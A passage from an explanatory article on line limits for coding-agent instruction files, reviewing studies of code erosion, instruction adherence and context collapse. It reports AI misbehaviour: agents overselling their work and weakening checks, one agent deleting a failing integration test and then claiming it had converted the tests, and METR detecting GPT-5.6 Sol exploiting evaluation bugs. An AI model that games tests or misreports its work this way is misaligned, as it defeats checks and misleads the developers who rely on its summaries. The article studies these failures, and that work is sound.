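where CC (cyclomatic complexity) counts the independent paths through the function and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions where CC is above 10. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. Ten small functions with 2 paths and 25 lines each have a combined mass of 100, so a program made of all eleven has an erosion of 200/300, or 0.67. If the agent keeps adding features to the big function, erosion rises even while everything works.

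Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human-written repositories. Human code declined more slowly, with erosion rising in 53% of the repositories. The comparison of speeds is rough because every stage of the benchmark adds a feature, while changes to a human repository range from small fixes to rewrites.

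The agents in SlopCodeBench mostly failed the tests, and even the best model, GPT 5.5, fully passed only 14.8% of the stages. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that quality can decline over many edits when nobody measures it than that agents meet a target while missing its purpose. An agent that shortens an instruction file every month could similarly weaken it a little each time.

One part of the study comes closer to testing a line limit. The researchers told three models to avoid a list of verbose and over-engineered patterns. GPT 5.5's verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21 and its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the number of stages it fully passed also fell, from 29 to 18 (9.2% of the stages). GPT 5.4's full-pass rate fell by 1.5 percentage points, and GPT 5.3 Codex's did not fall. For most of the models, the code started out better but still got worse from stage to stage.

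The instruction may have made GPT 5.5 leave out code that looked like clutter but handled unusual inputs, though Orlanski and colleagues don't show what was left out. The baseline scores also come from each model's best ordinary run, so they probably include some luck. If the runs with the new instruction were not chosen in the same way, part of the drop is the regressional effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

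### How often agents misreport their work

Benchmarks can't measure how common these problems are in everyday use, so *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for them in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share, and the rest from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. The study used an AI judge to check for overselling, where the agent overstates how complete or well checked its work is, and monitor evasion, where it weakens a review or check without permission.

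In one session, a developer asked an agent to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent couldn't get one test to pass, so it deleted it, then wrote in its summary that it had converted the integration tests. This is the closest match in these studies to the deleted cleanup rule. The agent removed a safeguard, and a developer who read only the summary would have thought the job was done.

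Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the 4,788 SWE-chat sessions checked for it, and severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. The study's headline figure of around 2% therefore applies only to the public SWE-chat data, and the rate across both sources is closer to 1%. Zhang warns against using the results to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

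The rates depend heavily on the AI judge. Zhang's team checked samples by hand and used another model to generate arguments against every severe verdict, which should have removed many false alarms. But the percentages exclude milder cases. Overselling is also not always metric gaming, since an agent can exaggerate its success when nobody has set a target.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. Agents misreported their work in 22.6% of these episodes and broke an explicit instruction in 38.3%. These are shares of episodes where something had already gone wrong, so they can't be compared with Zhang's much lower rates, which are for all sessions. Both studies use SWE-chat data, so they are not fully independent.

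Tang and colleagues found that problems became less common overall, but violated instructions and misreporting made up a growing share of those that remained. Their method can find only problems that developers noticed and mentioned, so it would miss the loss of the cleanup rule, which nobody objected to.

### What counts as success

A score can also change greatly depending on how the evaluator treats gaming. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task did not allow.

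| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it is not a neutral compromise. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

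Line counts raise the same question about scoring. Before a team looks at how often its agents succeed at shortening files, it has to decide how to score the files that lost something important.

People sometimes find the flaw in a metric before an agent does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a tool that scored how well agents found relevant material in a code repository. The tool's scoring included a reward for recall, the share of the relevant material that the agent returned. If 10 of a repository's 1,000 files are relevant, an agent that returns all 1,000 has perfect recall. Jarmak withdrew the reward after one day, once this flaw had been found.

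The new default score, F1, also takes account of precision, the share of the returned material that is relevant:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Returning all 1,000 files gives a precision of 0.01, so the F1 score is only about 0.02. Jarmak doesn't report that any agent exploited the old reward, and presents the episode as an illustration, not as evidence of how often this happens.

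An agent can maximise recall by returning everything, but it can meet a line limit with an empty file. Jarmak notes that a score that penalises volume can still be gamed, for example by returning too little or compressing the text too aggressively. In about a minute, a developer can look for the worst file that would still pass and see that the limit needs a second check.

### Which causes the studies can identify

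The maintainers' review and SlopCodeBench evaluated only the finished code, so they can't show whether an agent didn't know that something mattered, had learned to aim for passing the check, or knowingly defeated its purpose.

There is some evidence that agents can be unaware of their mistakes. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business management software. The software returned an error when the agent's code was faulty, but usually did nothing when the agent broke a company policy or made a poor business decision. The agent almost always reported success, and the researchers concluded that it was unaware of its shortcomings. In one case it made up a rule that damaged LED boards had to be stored in the fridge. A confident report doesn't prove that an agent was unaware of a mistake, but an agent has little chance to correct a mistake if it gets no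 sign of one.

Tang and colleagues also tried to label causes. In 44.1% of the episodes where agents misread what a developer wanted, the request had left out something important. When agents broke instructions, the cause was labeled as a failure to follow instructions 73.7% of the time, which describes what happened more than why. The cause labels are also among the study's least reliable. The AI that assigned them matched the experts' final labels 72% of the time, and the two experts initially agreed with each other on only 65% of cases.

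SpecBench offers a better test of whether agents work only to pass the visible tests. The researchers made some of the combined-feature tests visible and ran the tasks again. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The specification had already required those combinations, so the agent apparently could do the work but did not until a visible test checked for it. The new tests may also have helped by making the requirement clearer. But the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others, which may have been too difficult.

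None of these experiments compared the same model before and after training that rewarded passing checks. Zhao and colleagues do cite a benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. This result supports Acemoglu's suspicion about training, but only for exploits, which were rare in SpecBench compared with more ordinary failures.

Researchers usually need an agent's reasoning to show that it knew what it was doing, and Zhang's judge could read that reasoning when the session logs included it. The judging instructions, printed in full in the LessWrong version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, exclude honest mistakes from the severe cases if the agent had some basis for its claim, and include cases where its reasoning shows that it knew the claim was false. A case can also be severe without proof of intent, if the agent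 invented something or the consequences were serious, so the 1.8% is not a rate of deliberate deception.

Even the deleted test is ambiguous. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed the test, so it knew that the summary left something out. But it also wrote that "most of the core functionality remains intact", which suggests that it considered the loss minor. It may not have known what the test was for.

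## Deciding whether to set a line limit

An agent can't game a target that nobody sets, so the owner of the 260-line file should first decide what a limit is for. A limit could free up space in the context window, make the agent follow the file more reliably, or give the team less text to maintain. The best cut depends on the purpose. Deleting one long paragraph may free more context than deleting five short rules, but if the agent is losing track of its rules, deleting the five rules may help more.

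### Where the figure of 200 comes from

Anthropic bases its 200-line recommendation on context and adherence, but in its troubleshooting advice it writes only that longer files "may reduce adherence". It gives no measurements to support either reason or the 200-line figure.

Claude Code shows a warning when the main instruction file exceeds the recommended length, but still loads the whole file, up to 4 MiB. It also warns when several files that are each short enough are too long together. The recommendation is easy to confuse with the 200-line cutoff for MEMORY.md, an index of notes that the agent writes for itself. Only the first 200 lines or 25KB of that file, whichever comes first, load when a session starts.

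Shortening a single file saves only a little context. If a line averages 15 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text, the 260-line file takes up 3,900 tokens, about 2% of a 200,000-token context window. Cutting 61 lines saves less than half a percent of the window. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested how well five models could recall facts from an invented reference work and found almost perfect recall with up to about 64,000 tokens of text. Recalling a fact is easier than obeying a rule throughout a long session, but a few thousand tokens are unlikely to be a problem by themselves. The saving matters more in a large shared repository where each session loads many instruction files.

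### Whether agents follow shorter files better

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested the claim about adherence directly. Each instruction file told Claude Code to start every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an audit system, and a script checked whether it had. In the main project, the agent never wrote the comment without an instruction file (0 of 524 functions), so the comment's presence was good evidence that the agent was following the rule. Over 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the file's length, the rule's position, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule.

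With a 25-line file, the agent complied in 60.0% of functions, compared with 65.2% at 100 lines, 67.7% at 250 and 64.0% at 500. Compliance was lowest with the shortest file, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

A result like this can also mean that there was too little data, so McMillan calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. For file size it was 0.096, so the results were about ten times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under the alternative. With other assumptions about how large an effect might be, that ratio ranged from about five to about fifty. The Bayes factor for a contradictory instruction was 0.053, which also supports no effect.

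The evidence on length is limited. Only 200 of the 1,650 sessions, 50 at each length, were part of the main comparison of sizes, and these all used one model on one project. McMillan estimates that the test would miss a real ten-point effect about 30% of the time. The tested rule was also trivial to follow and applied to every function, whereas the cleanup rule applies perhaps twice a year and the agent has to notice when it does.

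Even so, the agent missed 40% of the functions with a file of only 25 lines. The task affected compliance more than file length did, with 71.3% compliance when the agent built a new dashboard and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote in a session, although the decline was uneven and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. If an agent forgets a rule late in a session, a hook that repeats the rule may help more than a shorter file.

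### More rules, lower adherence

There is much better evidence that models follow instructions less reliably when given more of them. Eliav asked models to write a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word-count range, an exact closing sentence and a list of forbidden words. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 93.8% of its essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80.

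Some of this decline would occur even if the model kept each rule as reliably as before. If it keeps each rule with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it keeps all N rules with probability p^N. Sonnet's result with 10 rules implies that p is about 0.994. At that reliability, 77% of essays with 40 rules would be perfect. The observed figure was 23.8%, so the model must also have become worse at keeping individual rules. Eliav reports that the collapse by 80 rules still appears when the scoring covers only the five rules present at every count. Adding new rules apparently made the old ones harder to keep.

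*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that adding instructions reduced models' success at following all of them together more than their success at following each one. In its coding tasks, the share of programs that passed the tests and satisfied every instruction fell sharply.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested simpler rules, each requiring the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, could follow about 37 or 38 rules while still making 95% of the replacements correctly. The paper also reviews an experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which 20 models had to include up to 500 specified words in a business report. The best model included 68% of the 500. Another result in the review is encouraging for the cleanup rule, although the experiment did not involve instruction files. Mittal found that giving models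 a second task at the same time hardly affected how well they obeyed prohibitions.

McMillan's result is compatible with all of this because not every line is an instruction. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) used AI models to classify the statements in instruction files. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and 17.6% were references, such as commands and pointers. McMillan lengthened the files with text on typical topics but did not control how many rules that text contained.

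If each line of the 260-line file holds one statement, in those proportions, the file has about 137 rules and 77 descriptions. An agent could reach 199 lines by deleting 61 descriptions, which would leave all 137 rules, or by deleting 61 rules, which would leave 76. If adherence depends on the number of rules, only the second cut would improve it, but that cut is also more likely to remove the cleanup rule.

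The rules in an instruction file also rarely all apply at once. Each of Eliav's rules applied to every essay, but the cleanup rule doesn't apply when an agent is correcting a spelling mistake. So 137 rules in a file may be much easier to follow than 137 rules for a single essay. None of these experiments separates the number of rules in a file from the number that apply to the current task.

### What the file costs and what it buys

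Anyone who sets a line limit also assumes that the remaining lines are worth keeping. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested this by giving four coding agents real programming tasks with no instruction file, an AI-generated file, or a file written by the project's developers. The developers' files came from 12 less well-known Python projects, which supplied 138 tasks.

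On those tasks, the agents' average success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' files than with no file, and about 2 points lower with generated files. Neither difference from having no file was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was (p = 0.038). On 300 tasks from more popular projects, generated files lowered success by half a point. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23% on average, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

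The agents spent more largely because they followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, searched more of the code and used the recommended tools. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing instructions from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost per task on the 12 projects fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no detectable change in success. A developer who wants cheaper sessions should check what work the instructions add, because that work can cost more than the text itself.

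Repository overviews are good candidates for cutting. Agents that had one did not reach the relevant files any sooner, probably because the project's documentation already contained the same information. When the researchers deleted the other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average, so an overview may be worth keeping in a project with no other documentation.

File length showed no clear link to either success or cost. But the developers' files averaged only 641 words, and the longest had 2,003. At ten words a line, almost none would have exceeded 200 lines, so the study provides little evidence about longer files.

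The results do not show that instruction files are useless. Success meant passing tests, and those tests would not detect damage to a billing export. The developers may also have wanted the extra testing that raised the cost. The findings on cost are unsettled, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study of Codex agents that reported efficiency gains with AGENTS.md files.

### Lines that are no longer true

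Outdated lines are a better reason to cut. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, a file might tell the agent to report messages with print when every module used logging. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project.

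In the 160 runs without extra guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the agent receives the two sources. The software presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train AI models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that malicious text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of an agent. An outdated description of the code therefore gets priority over the code itself.

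Two samples of repositories suggest that teams often don't maintain their instruction files. In 441 company repositories, 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after they were first added. Of 356 public repositories, 23.0% had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. An unchanged file isn't necessarily wrong, but somebody has to keep each line accurate, and a shorter file is easier to check.

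A line limit is still a poor way to remove outdated lines, because an agent can reach 199 lines while keeping every outdated one. Xu and Wu's remedy was a sentence in the user's personal instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation. This raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting existing code.

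However, the file was always the outdated source in their projects. If a team has just adopted a new convention and most of its code still uses the old one, the same sentence could lead an agent to keep using the old one. The sentence also wouldn't help if nothing in the code shows whether the cleanup script still interferes with the billing export, so someone who knows the system would have to decide whether the cleanup rule is outdated.

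### Choosing what to count

Other measures may fit the purpose of the limit better than lines do, but each has its own cheap way out.

| Measure | What it tracks | Effort to measure | Cheapest way to satisfy it without a better file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | How far a person has to scroll | One command | Join several rules into one very long line |
| Bytes | How much text the file holds | One command | Delete the reasons and keep the bare rules |
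| Tokens in the file | How much context this file uses | A tool that counts tokens | Move text into an imported file that loads anyway |
| Number of instructions | How many demands the agent has to handle | Someone has to read and classify every statement | Join two rules with "and" |
| Tokens loaded per session | How much context all the instruction files use | Checks of several typical sessions | Move a rule to a file that doesn't load when the agent needs it |
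| Adherence on test tasks | Whether the agent follows the tested rules | Dozens of agent runs for each version | Delete every rule that no test covers |

Combining two measures can close a loophole. MEMORY.md's limit of 200 lines or 25KB allows an average of about 125 bytes per line, so joining lines gains little. Tokens track context use more closely than bytes do, but they also depend on formatting. Eliav found that the same content took about 26% more tokens in markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists) than in plain text, and 37% more as a table. Removing the markdown would cut the token count by about a fifth without losing information. It probably wouldn't change adherence much, since no format was reliably better in Eliav's tests, although Anthropic believes that headings and bullet points help.

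The number of instructions is the measure that best fits the evidence on adherence, but instructions are hard to count. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, people agreed only 82% to 83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description. For example, "We use logging for messages" describes the code, but most developers would also expect an agent to obey it.

Tokens loaded per session is the right measure of context use, and it encourages moving rarely needed rules out of the main file. Moving the cleanup rule could be dangerous, because Claude Code can delay loading a rule until the agent reads or edits a matching file. An agent can run the cleanup script without opening it, so the rule may not be loaded when the script runs.

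Adherence on test tasks comes closest to what the developer wants, but it takes the most effort to measure. McMillan's 50 sessions per file length were too few to detect a ten-point difference reliably. Tests are also likely to cover common rules, because rare situations take more work to set up. If the developer keeps whichever file scores best on the tests, the cleanup rule is no better protected than it was under a line limit.

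A number can also be useful without being a target. A warning at 200 lines, for example, can prompt someone to read the file and check it for problems, which can be worthwhile even if they delete nothing.

### A ceiling or "as short as possible"

If the developer does set a number, "at most 200 lines" is safer than "as short as possible". Suppose again that the 260-line file has seventy duplicated lines. The agent can meet the 200-line limit by deleting sixty of them. If it is asked to make the file as short as possible, deleting all seventy still leaves 190 lines, and it could shorten the file further by cutting any of the remaining rules. The agent would have to judge for itself when to stop.

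A ceiling limits how much the agent has to cut but doesn't control which lines it chooses, so the cleanup rule could still be among the first sixty lines it deletes. The ceiling also needs to suit the file. If only twenty lines are duplicated, 240 would be sensible.

The pressure to cut can also return later, because a file just cut to 200 lines will soon need another rule. Under a permanent limit, each new rule then replaces an old one, most likely one whose purpose nobody remembers. A limit that applies only to a single cleanup avoids this. If a team wants a permanent limit, a person should review the file when it goes over, instead of having it trimmed automatically.

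### When to set no number

A developer can also describe which lines to remove. In its best-practices guide, Anthropic suggests asking of each line, "Would removing this cause Claude to make mistakes?" and cutting it if the answer is no. This is a better test than length because it relates to the file's purpose. But an agent that doesn't know about the billing export may wrongly answer no for the cleanup rule.

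An Anthropic course page recommends cutting a generated file down to what a new joiner would need on day one, including the things Claude keeps getting wrong. The cleanup rule could fail this test as well, because a new colleague may not need it for months and the agent may never have broken it. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* says Anthropic has deleted many of its older constraints because newer models can rely on context and judgement. However, a model can't use judgement to notice a clash between two jobs if nothing in the context mentions it.

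It makes sense to set a line limit only after someone has read the file and found enough lines that can safely be cut to meet it. The developer in the running example hadn't done this. The complaint was that the agent overlooked some of its rules, and McMillan found no evidence that shorter files solve that problem. It would have been better to ask the agent for a list of duplicated, contradictory and outdated lines, with proposed edits for a person to approve. Claude Code's prompt audit does roughly this for outdated and conflicting instructions, and changes nothing until the developer tells it to apply the edits.

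## How an agent can get a file under the limit

If a developer sets a limit anyway, an agent can meet it in several ways, which affect the file very differently. To compare them, this section uses a new invented example, more detailed than the 260-line file. The new file has 320 lines and a limit of 200, so its line count must fall by 120. The line lengths are also invented, but warnings tend to be much longer than directory entries.

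| Part of the file | Average characters per line | Lines before | After a sound cut | After a damaging cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory listing | 30 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| General style advice | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Build and test commands | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Headings and blank lines | 10 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Rare hazards | 200 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Reason notes | 150 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total lines** | | 320 | 200 | 200 |
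| **Total characters** | | 23,700 | 19,200 | 8,800 |

The cleanup rule is one of the 50 lines on rare hazards, and one of the reason notes describes the night the script ran during the billing export. Both cuts leave the file at exactly 200 lines, so the line count is the same whether or not the cleanup rule is kept.

### What the sound cut removes

The sound way to shorten the file is to delete the directory listing and half of the style advice, because an agent can recover the listing with one command and a current model will choose clear variable names without the advice.

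Anthropic's guidance on directory layouts is inconsistent. The checkup in Claude Code proposes cutting them, but Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* lists them as a natural fit for the main file. The evidence supports cutting them, at least for projects with other documentation, because Gloaguen and colleagues found that overviews didn't get agents to the relevant files any sooner.

Somebody still has to read the lines before deleting them. Even if 89 lines of the listing are safe to delete, another might be a warning, such as "legacy/ (do not edit, a partner's system reads these files)". In the style advice, "Write readable code" can go, but "store all dates in UTC" may be a decision that the rest of the system depends on.

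A developer's blog post, *CLAUDE.md: 296 to 142 Lines After an Audit*, describes a real cut of this kind to the instruction file of an authentication service. For each line, the developer asked whether a senior colleague reading the code would miss anything without it. The 154 deleted lines consisted of:

- 42 lines of directory tree
- 31 lines on standard patterns in the Go programming language
- 28 lines of how-to instructions that the project's build file already covers
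- 22 lines of naming conventions
- 18 lines on tools and dependencies
- 13 lines on the automated build process

The developer kept rules that the code does not reveal. One is that the service checks for revoked certificates in two places and needs both checks, which an agent could easily mistake for duplication.

This is one person's account of one file. The developer reports that the agent then quoted the file less and followed its rules better, but describes no test of either claim. The list of deletions is more useful, because other developers can judge it. Someone applying the deletion test would probably keep the cleanup rule, but only if they knew about the clash with the billing export.

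### Why the damaging cut can look better

An agent that compares each line with the project will find good support for the wrong lines, such as a directory listing that matches the directories or style advice that matches most of the code. It may find no support for warnings about hazards, such as the cleanup rule, and could reasonably conclude that they are obsolete.

Notes that explain the reason for a rule seem redundant because the instructions are complete without them. An agent can obey "never run the cleanup script during the billing export" without knowing what happened last time. The note matters more to someone deciding whether to delete the rule or apply it to a new export job.

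An agent can shorten a file by deleting headings, but this is unsafe when a heading contains a condition. If a command that wipes the database appears under "Staging server only", deleting the heading makes the command dangerous. There is some evidence that agents can otherwise follow instructions without headings. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested agents with *skills*, which are folders of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A small model succeeded in 37.5% of runs with the instructions as plain running text, and in 29.2% with the same instructions under headings with extra labels. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that headings helped.

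The damaging cut also removes more of the invented file, 63% of its characters compared with 19% for the sound cut, because hazards and their reasons take whole sentences to explain. A developer who added a token count as a second check would therefore probably prefer the damaging version.

The extra saving in tokens may not lower the bill. Xu and Wu's shortened skills had up to 54% fewer tokens than the originals, but on the small model the average cost per task was slightly higher with every shortened version. On a larger model, the two shortened versions tested cost about 1% and 15% less than the original. The skill was a small part of what the agent processed, and the provider billed 95% of all input at a reduced rate because it repeated earlier input.

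The next few sessions won't reveal the mistake either. Everyday tasks mostly need the build and test commands, which both cuts keep.

### Joining lines and deleting short ones

An agent can also reach 200 lines without choosing whole lines to delete. The table compares four ways to do this with the invented file.

| Route to 200 lines | Characters loaded at the start of a session | What happens to the content | Sign to look for |
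|---|---|---|---|
| Join lines | 23,700 | All of it stays but is harder to review | The longest line is much longer |
| Merge specific rules into vague ones | 6,800 | The topics stay but the details go | Names, numbers and commands are missing |
| Move text to imported files | About 23,700 | All of it stays | More files load at the start |
| Move text to files that load when relevant | 6,800 | All of it stays but is absent from some sessions | The agent meets a hazard before the file about it has loaded |

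In this example, the file ends up with the same number of lines and characters whether the agent merges rules or moves text to files that load when relevant. Merging destroys the cleanup rule, while moving it keeps it in another file, so you can't tell from both counts together which edit the agent made.

The agent can join the 140 lines of style advice, hazards and reason notes seven at a time, which leaves 20 lines. Replacing a line break with a space doesn't change the number of characters, so the agent has as much to read as before. If the original file wrapped its sentences at 80 characters, the agent could lower the line count just by unwrapping them.

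Joining lines mainly makes the file harder for people to maintain. Version control usually compares files line by line, so when someone later edits one of seven joined rules, the reviewer sees a change to a line of about 900 characters and can easily miss a warning deleted from the middle. A command that prints the length of the longest line will reveal the joining, since seven hazards in a row come to about 1,400 characters.

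Deleting only short lines also lowers the line count while barely changing the file's size. One developer began trimming a 51 KB instruction file by removing finished items, merging overlapping tables and deleting short sub-points. The file went from 587 lines to 528 but stayed at 51 KB, presumably after rounding. Most of the text was in long lines, especially warnings, which the first round had left alone. The developer then moved much of the text to other files, which reduced the main file to 15 KB. This is also a single self-report, and the developer measured only the file's size afterwards.

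### Merging specific rules into vague ones

Merging saves much more text than joining. In the invented file, the agent might turn the 50 lines of hazards into five lines such as "take care with scheduled jobs", cut the style advice from 60 lines to 15, and drop the 30 lines of reason notes. Together, these changes remove exactly 120 lines.

The lost detail is hard to notice at a glance because the shortened file still mentions every topic. A developer who remembers a warning about scheduled jobs will find one. But the new line doesn't name the cleanup script or the billing export, so an agent about to run the script could believe it was already being careful.

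*Claude Code compressed my CLAUDE.md*, another developer's blog post, gives an example of a rule that becomes vague. The original rule names the five currencies a program accepts, the error code for any other currency, the identifier to log, and the tests to write. The vague version is "Handle currency correctly. Add tests." The post presents this as a danger to avoid, not as something that happened to the developer's file.

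The file shrank from 1,525 lines to 368. The developer showed Claude Code one long paragraph rewritten as a short rule and told it to apply the same pattern everywhere. The developer estimated that the file went from about 15,000 tokens to about 5,000. Lines fell by 76% and tokens by 67%, so the average line grew from about 10 tokens to 14.

The developer describes the new file as easier to follow and trust, but reports no test of the agent's behaviour. The post doesn't list what was deleted, so readers can't judge whether anything important was lost. It sensibly recommends compressing the prose and keeping hard-won lessons as separate entries, each with a note on when it applies.

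A developer can detect this kind of merging by searching the new file for every script name, number, command and date in the old one. Some will be missing for good reasons, such as the names in a deleted directory listing. But if a section still discusses scheduled jobs and no longer names the cleanup script, the agent has probably made the rule vague.

There is some evidence that rewording does more harm than deletion. Xu and Wu gave the small model 40 tasks with several versions of each skill and ran every task three times. The model succeeded in 42.5% of runs with the original skills and in 44.2% when a program had deleted some sentences and kept the rest word for word. When a language model had rewritten the skills, success fell to the 37.5% and 29.2% mentioned above. The rewriting model hadn't seen the tasks, much as an agent shortening an instruction file doesn't know what future sessions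 will need.

The two rewrites might have done worse partly because they were shorter, though. They removed 39% and 34% of the text, while the program removed only about 22%. The largest drop, 13.3 percentage points, was also not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for eight comparisons.

### When a model keeps rewriting its own guidance

Repeated rewriting can lose much more than a single merge. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *context collapse* for the loss that can occur when a model has to rewrite all of its accumulated guidance at every step. Its example comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks with apps, such as those for email and payments.

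After 60 steps, the guidance was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite reduced the guidance to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent with no accumulated guidance.

This sudden collapse is a single case, which the paper uses to introduce a competing method. That method adds new lessons as separate entries, which ordinary code then merges into the existing guidance without a full rewrite. In a later comparison on AppWorld, the new method completed 76.2% of tasks with separate entries and 67.3% with full rewriting. Full rewriting still beat having no guidance, so it doesn't always end in collapse. The paper also notes that some tasks need little guidance, such as a number puzzle with a fixed strategy, which may need only one reusable rule.

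The loss can also be gradual. *AnalogAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that design electronic circuits, includes a case study in which the agent's saved text shrank from 4,100 tokens to 1,400 over 30 rounds. By the tenth round, the text still had general rules about voltages but had lost the record of how the circuit had failed. In the invented file, this would be like keeping some of the rules and losing the notes that explained why.

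More recent models have the same problem. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent full control of its own notes while it worked through 400 steps of grid puzzles. With all four models they tested, accuracy rose at first and then declined. With GPT-5.5 it peaked at 80% and ended at 68%, below the 78% it reached without notes. Claude Sonnet 5 went from a peak of 58% to 48%, still better than its 40% without notes.

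In one example, a small model rewrote its notes on a single puzzle 50 times. The puzzle required it to recolour the largest object. The first version of the notes included the phrase "max size", but the fiftieth had only "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader could no longer tell what to look for.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested which part of the process caused the damage, this time forcing GPT-5.4 to update its notes at every step. It scored 43.2% when it could rewrite existing notes and 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them. It did best, at 76.6%, when it kept the original worked examples. If this carries over to instruction files, deleting whole rules is safer than rewording them, though it still loses what those rules said.

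How often the model rewrites its notes also seems to matter. The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. It still solved all of them when it wrote notes from the whole set at once, but when it updated the notes after each puzzle, it solved only about half by the tenth round. Cutting the full 320-line file once is closer to the first case, while a permanent limit is closer to the second, because an agent trims the file whenever someone adds a rule and each trim starts from the result of the last one.

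### Moving text to other files

An agent can move text to another file without changing the words, but whether this reduces context use depends on when the other file loads. In Claude Code, a line such as @docs/hazards.md imports that file into the main one. Anthropic's documentation says this helps with organisation but doesn't reduce context use, because imported files load together with the file that imports them. If an agent moves 121 lines out of a 320-line file and adds one import line, the main file has 200 lines, but the next session loads slightly more text than before.

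Some developers may still expect imports to save context. An earlier version of Anthropic's page recommended splitting a growing file "using imports or .claude/rules/ files", and that passage did not distinguish between how much context each uses. The /context command lists the instruction files loaded at the start of a session, so developers can use it to see that text moved into an imported file still loads.

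Punctuation can also make an import fail. Claude Code doesn't import a path in quotation marks or backticks, which programmers often put around file names. If an agent writes the path in backticks, the hazards will no longer load at the start of every session, even though the main file still appears to point to them.

Files that load only when relevant do free up context. In the invented file, the agent could move all the hazards and reason notes and 40 lines of style advice, leaving 6,800 characters to load at the start. Claude Code has several ways to do this:

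| Where the text goes | When it loads |
|---|---|
| A rule tied to certain file paths | When the agent reads, writes or edits a matching file |
| An instruction file in a subdirectory | When the agent reads, writes or edits another file there |
| A skill | When the user calls it, or when the agent matches its description to the task |
| An ordinary file that the main file tells the agent to read | When the agent decides to open it |

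Whether a hazard can safely move depends on what triggers it. One of Anthropic's examples of a rule that suits a file path is that developers add new database migrations but never change old ones. An agent would normally have to open an old migration to change it, which loads the rule. The cleanup rule is a poor fit because an agent can run the script without opening it.

A skill could work for the cleanup rule if its description told the agent to use it before running the script. The description loads at the start of every session, so the agent would at least have a reminder. A sentence in the main file telling the agent to read the hazards before running any maintenance script would serve much the same purpose and add only one line.

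The developer with the 51 KB file used a sentence of this kind, telling the agent to read a file of 57 warnings before writing any Java code. The approach is more promising here because it's easy to recognise when a task involves writing Java, but the developer didn't report how often the agent opened the warnings file.

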